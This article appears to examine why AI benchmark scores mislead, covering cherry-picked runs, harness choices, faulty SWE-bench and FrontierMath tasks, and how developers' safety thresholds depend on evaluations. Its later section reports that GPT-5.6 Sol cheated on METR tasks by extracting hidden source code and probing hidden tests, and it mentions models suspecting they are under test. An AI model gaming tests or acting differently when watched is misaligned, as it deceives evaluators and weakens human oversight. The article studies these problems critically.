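Arena then tested the released version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. A customer who had chosen Maverick for its rating would have received a model that Arena's voters liked much less. Arena now lists a score before general release only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model.

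Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was senior enough to know what colleagues said about the launch, but he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

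### One model, two harnesses

A developer can also choose how to run a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's launch-day results with two harnesses. The benchmark's puzzle games come without instructions, so a model has to learn the rules by playing.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

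| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, before Astra appeared. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to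 38.3% on the public puzzles, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI considers the higher scores more realistic because it uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AI with human-like general ability should be able to solve the games with this harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

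Both positions are reasonable, but a comparison between models has to use the same harness for both. Many reports, including early ones from the technology site The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The site's later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. Astra still leads by 55 points, but the mixed comparison put the gap at 92. An investor who took all 92 points as progress between models would have credited Astra with 37 points that came from changing the harness.

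Outsiders also disagree about whether rivals could have used the same help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both accounts could be right if anyone can use the features with OpenAI's models but a rival has to build an equivalent for its own. Nvidia apparently did something similar for Claude Opus 5, which went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with Nvidia's harness. A customer who plans to use Astra with these features should look at the higher score, but also ask how other models do with similar support.

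OpenAI also chose which effort level to report for the headline score. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, while the launch announcement gave 99.9%, the result at high effort. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it reports the highest score at any effort. This rule added only about a point here, but the published score is still the best of several runs.

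### Choosing benchmarks and runs

Developers also decide which benchmarks go into the table. Two equally good models might still score differently on each of 40 benchmarks, by chance or by speciality, with the differences having a standard deviation of two points. If one developer publishes only its ten best comparisons, its model will appear about two and a half points better on average, although a complete table would show no difference. Nobody can work out the other 30 results from the ten published.

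The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro compared less well with American models on tests chosen by CAISI than on those in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI, a testing centre in the American institute NIST, tested the model in April 2026. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so a faulty test set-up is a less likely explanation for the difference. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* puts V4 about eight months behind the leading American models overall. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026).

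DeepSeek may not have hidden any results. Developers work hardest on the tests they follow, so their models would tend to do better on those tests even if they published every result. CAISI's selection may not be neutral either, since CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI. It also used a generic harness and a limited budget for tasks that require tools, which may suit some models better than others. But anyone choosing a model for new software work would learn more from the CAISI comparison than from DeepSeek's table alone.

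Benchmarks missing from a table are harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, says OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, out of Astra's launch materials. The score may have been disappointing, or the company may not have run the test.

Some of the numbers OpenAI did publish changed after the launch. Forlini compared saved copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that scores normally vary by a few points with the exact version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the table to show its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing",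 or repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that the technical report omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't calculate its standard error.

The saved copies fit either explanation. Most changes favoured Astra, but OpenAI reversed several of them, and two others raised Anthropic models' scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model and the test set-up. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score, which would let outsiders tell whether a developer had corrected a mistake or searched for a better score.

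An independent test found much higher rates of hallucination than OpenAI reported. In OpenAI's table, the rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51% on its own knowledge benchmark. The tests differ, so the rates need not match, and both found a large improvement. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

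### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. People usually quote a shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a benchmark, one can write

S = Q + E

where S is the score, Q is the quality that a user cares about, and E is everything else that affects the score, including luck and familiarity with the test. Among models that nobody has tuned for the test, a higher S usually indicates a higher Q. When developers try to maximise S, they increase E as well.

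The score still carries some information about quality. In the earlier example of ten versions that truly differed, each extra point of measured rating corresponded on average to 0.8 points of real quality, and a reader who knew how the developer had chosen the winner could correct for the rest. This relationship stops holding when developers find easier ways to raise E than to raise Q, such as training a model to write longer and more cheerful answers. Further gains in the score may then bring little improvement in quality, and a correction based on older models no longer works.

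When a developer picks a lucky result, the model itself is unchanged, so its score tends to fall on a retest. Overfitting changes the model to suit the test, and the advantage can survive new questions of the same kind. Either becomes deliberate manipulation when the developer publishes the results expecting readers to believe something it knows is false. Scores alone can't establish intent, so proving it takes internal messages or testimony.

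The Llama 4 launch probably involved more than one of these. Meta had 27 private versions to choose from, and it tuned the version it entered on Arena to please voters. If LeCun is right that the team used different models for different benchmarks to improve the results, and left readers thinking they were seeing a single model, that part was manipulation. Nobody has given comparable testimony about the changes to Astra's table.

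### Who is misled

The developer usually knows more than its audience. Meta could see the results of all 27 versions, while a customer saw one rating. Forlini notes that confusion over Astra's scores comes before a possible OpenAI stock market listing in 2027. Investors who overestimate a model's lead may pay too much for the company or finance a larger training run using a method no better than its rivals'. They are unlikely to notice the mistake until independent testers or customers have used the model. Smaller developers can also lose funding or customers to a competitor that had more tries at an evaluation.

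A developer can mislead itself if it rewards its teams for published scores. A team judged on an Arena rating has reason to show its managers the best version and the most favourable harness, and the managers then know little more than the public. Something like this may have happened at Meta. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun says that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was very upset about the Llama 4 results and lost confidence in everyone involved. Managers can protect themselves by asking for the results of every run, including failures, and having a separate team retest the chosen model before they pay to scale up its design.

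## When the test is faulty or measures something else

If the test is faulty, a separate team that retests the model will get the same misleading score. An answer key can be wrong, and a grading program can reject good work or accept bad work. Even a test without mistakes can measure something that matters little to the decision.

### Two coding benchmarks and their audits

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, measures whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, somebody reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A grading program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail until the code solves the problem, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The fix has to pass them all.

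Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The developers added a warning that the setting was obsolete, and the hidden test requires that warning word for word. The model isn't shown the discussion in which they settled the wording, and it would fail the test if it made the setting work instead.

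OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its model GPT-4o was 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original.

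Some of the discarded tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o had failed all of them, dropping them would have raised its score to about 50%. The two scores suggest that it solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, compared with a third of the remaining tasks. This fits OpenAI's comment that the filter was probably overzealous.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

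In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a good solution didn't need. One task, from the code checker Pylint, could be passed only by creating a function called get_annotation, a name the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem with a function, but its tests come from a fix for three problems, so models often fixed only the described problem and failed. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

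OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that was missing from the task description but explained in the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for what they had memorized, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

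OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found many of the same faults. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers working in groups of five found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

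Some of Pro's tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. By either count, roughly a quarter of the benchmark had faults that should make a sound solution fail, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. A model that failed all of these tasks and solved the rest would score about 75 to 77%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Unless the reviewers were too quick to call tasks broken, that model must have passed some of these tasks by guessing the hidden requirements or having memorized them. OpenAI found a few cases of memorized material in Pro, though far fewer than in Verified.

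OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor. But it had helped create one and had recommended the other, and neither finding made it look good.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but many still contained mistakes. The early corrections were small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the institute fixed two problems in the hardest tier, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. When it regraded old answers to the problem with the faulty grader, it found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved that problem. The private set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

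In May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The final count was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

The errors therefore change what earlier scores mean. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the three easier tiers. In those tiers, 43% of the problems turned out to be faulty, so a model that failed every faulty problem could score at most 57%. When Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its capabilities index, it divides a score by the highest possible score, which turns GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% into about 88%.

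This correction may be too large, because a model can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem, for example by making the same mistake as the problem's author. But a developer who took the 50% at face value would have believed that half of the problems were still too hard for the best model, and might have spent heavily on mathematical training data when the model needed it much less than the score implied.

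### Why faults matter more near the top

Faulty questions do little harm when models fail most of the sound ones too. Let e be the share of questions that are faulty, in the sense that no model can satisfy the grader, and let q be the share of sound questions that a model gets right. The model fails a share e + (1 − e)(1 − q) of the whole test, so the share of its failures that are due to faults is

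e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − q))

The table shows what happens when 10% of the questions are faulty.

| Sound questions answered correctly | Measured score | Share of failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 98% | 88% | 85% |

A team often reads a model's failures to decide what to improve next. It would mostly find real gaps in ability if it read the failures of the weakest model in the table, but mostly mistakes in the test if it read those of the strongest. Training the strongest model to get those faulty questions right would teach it to guess what a careless question writer had in mind.

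SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that o3 kept failing. This also helps explain why the faults were found so late. In 2024, GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so anyone looking for the faulty ones would have had to search among many valid tasks that were too hard for the model.

Faults can also reverse a close ranking. Suppose again that 10% of the questions are faulty, and that two models answer 96% and 98% of the sound ones correctly. The better model leads by 1.8 points. If the weaker model has memorized enough of its training data to pass a quarter of the faulty questions, it gains 2.5 points and takes the lead. If the models had answered 60% and 80% of the sound questions correctly, the gap would have been 18 points, and the same gain would not have changed the order.

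The six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9% to 80.9%, could reflect either fast progress or mostly memorization. If the tasks outside the audit are sound and models never pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score is about 84%. In that case, the rise eliminated more than two thirds of the failures that a better model could still fix, so progress was fast even though it looked like a slowdown. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which are worth 6.2 points. If the leading models all had similar help from their training data, most of the rise could have come from memory.

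This benchmark gives a developer a reason to continue with a larger model only if the optimistic reading is right. The total score is consistent with both readings, so the developer would have to check whether the newer model gained its points on sound tasks or on faulty ones.

### What has to be true before a score justifies spending

A grader can apply its rule without error and still measure the wrong thing. In the ImageNet contest, a program got full marks for a picture if the correct label was among its five guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a photograph labelled as a miniature schnauzer. A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although all five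 would be sensible guesses for a photograph of a dog sitting in a street.

The two philosophers adapt a scheme from educational and psychological testing to deal with such problems. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models support a conclusion only when combined with certain assumptions. In this view, validity belongs to a particular use of a score, so a benchmark can be a sound basis for one decision and a poor basis for another. Someone who wants to use a score should state the conclusion, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

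Suppose a team reports that its new model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 75%, and asks for money to train a larger version. Most of the assumptions in the table come from Freiesleben and Zezulka's general list, adapted to the team's request.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The model is better at tasks of this kind | It had not seen the tasks, they are a fair sample, and there are enough of them |
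| It is better at other coding tests | The gain also appears with other projects and other scoring rules |
| It is better at software engineering | The tasks and the grader reflect what programmers do and need |
| The gain justifies spending money | It is worth more than it costs and does no wider harm |
| A larger version will keep the gain | Whatever produced the five points also works at a larger scale |

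It is doubtful that a five-point gain on 500 tasks shows the new model is better at tasks of this kind, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points and the gain is just under two standard errors. Comparing the two models task by task would probably give a clearer answer, but it would not help if the new model had seen more of the tasks in training, which OpenAI's findings make a serious possibility.

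Researchers often leave out even the statistical part of this check. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a review by Bean and others of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The other 84% may still have drawn correct conclusions, since a gap of 40 points on a thousand questions is convincing without a test. But when the gap is five points, readers have to work out the error themselves, which is difficult if the article omits the number of questions or the individual results.

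The team can check the claim about other coding tests fairly easily by running both models on different projects, preferably private ones that aren't in Python. It should expect the size of the gain to change. ImageNet's results carried over to new pictures in the same limited way, since the models' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed the same.

Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on the buyer. Solving five more tasks in a hundred may earn a lot for a company that sells a programming assistant but nothing for one that sells translation. Freiesleben and Zezulka also include fairness and wider effects among the conditions for a decision. These would matter if, for instance, a funder's choice of benchmark pushed a whole field towards the same kind of work.

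The assumption about a larger version is added here to their list, which covers existing models. It is probably the most specific to scaling. If the team gained its five points by improving the harness, a larger model might gain nothing further from the same change. If the team changed the training data, it would need trial runs at several sizes to see whether the gain is likely to hold at larger sizes.

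Given these doubts, the five points don't justify requesting the largest run the company can afford, but they could justify a much smaller request, enough to retest both models on new tasks and repeat the comparison at one or two larger sizes.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The claim about software engineering is harder to check, because somebody who knows the work has to judge it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers to do this for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would add each change to their project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

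Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose changes maintainers would accept for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower with maintainers as judges than with the automatic tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have made it into the software.

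Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified therefore fails some good solutions and passes some bad ones.

METR found few errors of the kind that OpenAI emphasised. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be the cause. METR's sample is also small, so one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

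The comparison between successive models is the most useful part for anyone who funds them. Of the 95 tasks in the sample, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 and its successor, Claude Opus 4, on 60, a gain of more than nine percentage points. The share that maintainers would accept hardly moved. Opus 4 had mostly turned changes that failed into changes that worked but needed rewriting, which was less progress than the benchmark gain suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better written. A maintainer might well have considered this the larger improvement, despite the smaller gain on the benchmark.

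METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers was rising about ten points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. It treats this as weak evidence because the difference doesn't hold for scikit-learn, and because it shrinks to about four points a year and is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

The 24-point gap may not reflect what the same models could do in practice. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so applying the figure to the models of late 2026 would require a new comparison.

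Larger changes seem to raise similar problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two big projects and found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, proper formatting or general quality. The original human solutions in that study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

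Even code that a maintainer eventually accepts may not save anyone time. In July 2025, METR reported that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools from early that year. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. The later study makes it a little less puzzling, since checking and repairing the code may take up the time developers save in writing it. An investor who reads a score of 50% as half of a programmer's work would expect far too much revenue from the model. That investor might notice the mistake only when customers failed to renew, unless somebody had first measured how long it takes to get from a request to finished code with and without the model.

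### When a faulty test still picks the right model

Benchmarks with many of these faults can still be used to compare models. When no model can pass a faulty question, every model loses the same points and the order doesn't change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after 42% of FrontierMath's problems were corrected, all the scores went up but the ranking of models was similar. Epoch AI also still includes SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks in its index, and METR says its findings are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

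This argument is strong for a developer choosing between two designs that differ by a wide margin, but it is much weaker when the scores are close and the faults affect some models more than others. In METR's sample, Claude Opus 4 passed 60 tasks and GPT-5 passed 61, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of the Anthropic models. A software company that chose GPT-5 for its one extra task would probably have had more code to rewrite. Correcting the benchmark's faulty tests would not have revealed this problem, because none of the tests measured code quality.

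A correct ranking is also not enough to decide how much to spend. A developer could have used the uncorrected FrontierMath to pick the better of two models for mathematics. But a best score of 50% would have suggested that the benchmark would stay useful for years, and the developer might have put off building a harder one until it had no benchmark hard enough to measure its next model.

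## Safety thresholds that depend on evaluations

A research team whose benchmarks have become too easy can still learn from what customers do with its models, but a safety team can't wait for that kind of evidence because it might be an attack.

The leading developers have therefore published policies that tie their safeguards to tests. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. Each policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or taking over AI research, and sets a threshold for every ability. The developer tests whether a new model has reached any of these thresholds. If the tests rule that out, the developer carries on with its existing safeguards. If they don't, the developer was originally supposed to add stronger safeguards or stop.

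### Ruling out an ability

Developers can rarely test a dangerous ability directly, so they usually choose an easier task that any model with the ability should manage. For example, a model that could replace an AI researcher should be able to make a slow program run much faster. A model that fails this task is very unlikely to be able to replace the researcher, but one that passes may still be very bad at choosing a research question.

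Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives a new model a 10% chance of having the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the easier test 99% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. The chance that the new model has the ability drops to about 1% if it fails the test, but rises only to about 11% if it passes. A low score is therefore a good reason to continue, and a high score removes that reason without showing that the model is dangerous.

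A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. A poor harness can hide an ability, as it did with Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested.

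As models improve, harmless ones start to pass the easier tests too. The developer then needs a harder test or some other argument for continuing.

### METR's time horizons

METR, which ran the study with software maintainers, also produces the best-known measure of how much work models can do on their own. The 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is how long people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Safety teams can interpret a time horizon more easily than a percentage on a quiz because they can compare it with the length of the jobs they worry about.

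METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on estimates by experts or on times from quality checks. The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

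p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t hours, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and k = 0.7, the model has about an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do half a day of an employee's job, because METR's human testers were new to each task and someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks are also mostly programming problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. The horizon is therefore more useful for ruling out an ability than for showing that a model has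 it. For example, a model that fails at tidy one-day tasks is unlikely to manage a messy research project lasting months.

In late 2025, METR used a time-horizon estimate to assess the risk of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the upper end was under six hours, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement.

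In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in its current set are that long. Suppose two models have true horizons of 32 and 64 hours, again with k = 0.7. If all five tasks take people 16 hours, the first model should complete 3.3 of them on average and the second 4.0, a difference of less than one task. On four-hour tasks they would succeed 89% and 94% of the time, so the shorter tasks hardly separate them either.

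Six attempts at one task reveal much less about a model's ability than one attempt at each of six tasks, because a model often gets the same result every time it repeats a task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR also has to decide what counts as completing a task. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard harness (METR, 2026). On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

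| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not published |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for finding where the curve crosses 50%.

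The scoring rule can strongly affect the result. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of five 16-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers exclude those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With k = 0.7, these rates alone would imply horizons of about 11, 32 and 63 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR's usual rule suits a customer, who wants the work done as instructed. It may be too lenient for a safety team, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and because the team should worry about a model that can find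 a way into hidden tests.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in the company's framework. That conclusion is plausible, but a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in capability, which a safety test should be able to detect.

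### Sixteen employees

Anthropic had run short of useful tests a few months earlier. Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 said that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations of AI research, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out autonomy at ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels (quoted by lifearchitect, 2026, in *The Memo*).

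*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post, gives the example of a task with a threshold of a 100-fold speedup, on which Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental harness. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The result was impressive, but beating the threshold by any margin would not show that the model could do the rest of a researcher's job.

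Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.

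Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then put the chance below 50%, while the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so the procedure could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. The survey also described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged people to play down what the model could do.

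Employees who use a model every day know things that a benchmark leaves out, such as how often they have to fix its work, but their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. METR already doubted, based on its own trials, that people can judge how much AI helps them. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

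METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied largely on its own measurements and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This is better evidence than the survey, but the public use came after the release, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

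METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Research could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher, if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

### Cleared by comparison

For its next models, Anthropic relied more on comparisons with models it had already assessed. In May 2026, it concluded in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not go beyond Anthropic's most capable earlier model. In July, it described Opus 5's AI research abilities as comparable to Mythos 5's. By September, it described Opus 5.5 as "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

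Comparing a new model with an older one is sensible when the older model has caused no serious trouble and the new one is no more capable. The comparison is much less informative when the new model is clearly more capable than any before it. Small gains can also add up. If each of five models is 10% better than the last, the fifth is 61% better than the starting point, even though each comparison showed only a 10% gain.

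Models can still improve on some tests. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, released in November, experts wrote research reports with the model's help, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results and agrees that the model stayed below Anthropic's threshold for developing novel weapons, but asks what result would have crossed it. A developer that doesn't name that result in advance can describe each increase as moderate and carry on.

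The tests of AI research leave less room for higher scores. Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also nearly completed a long internal task, of which earlier models had finished between half and three quarters.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research that covers more than the replacement of researchers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a developer can now reach it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial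 part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

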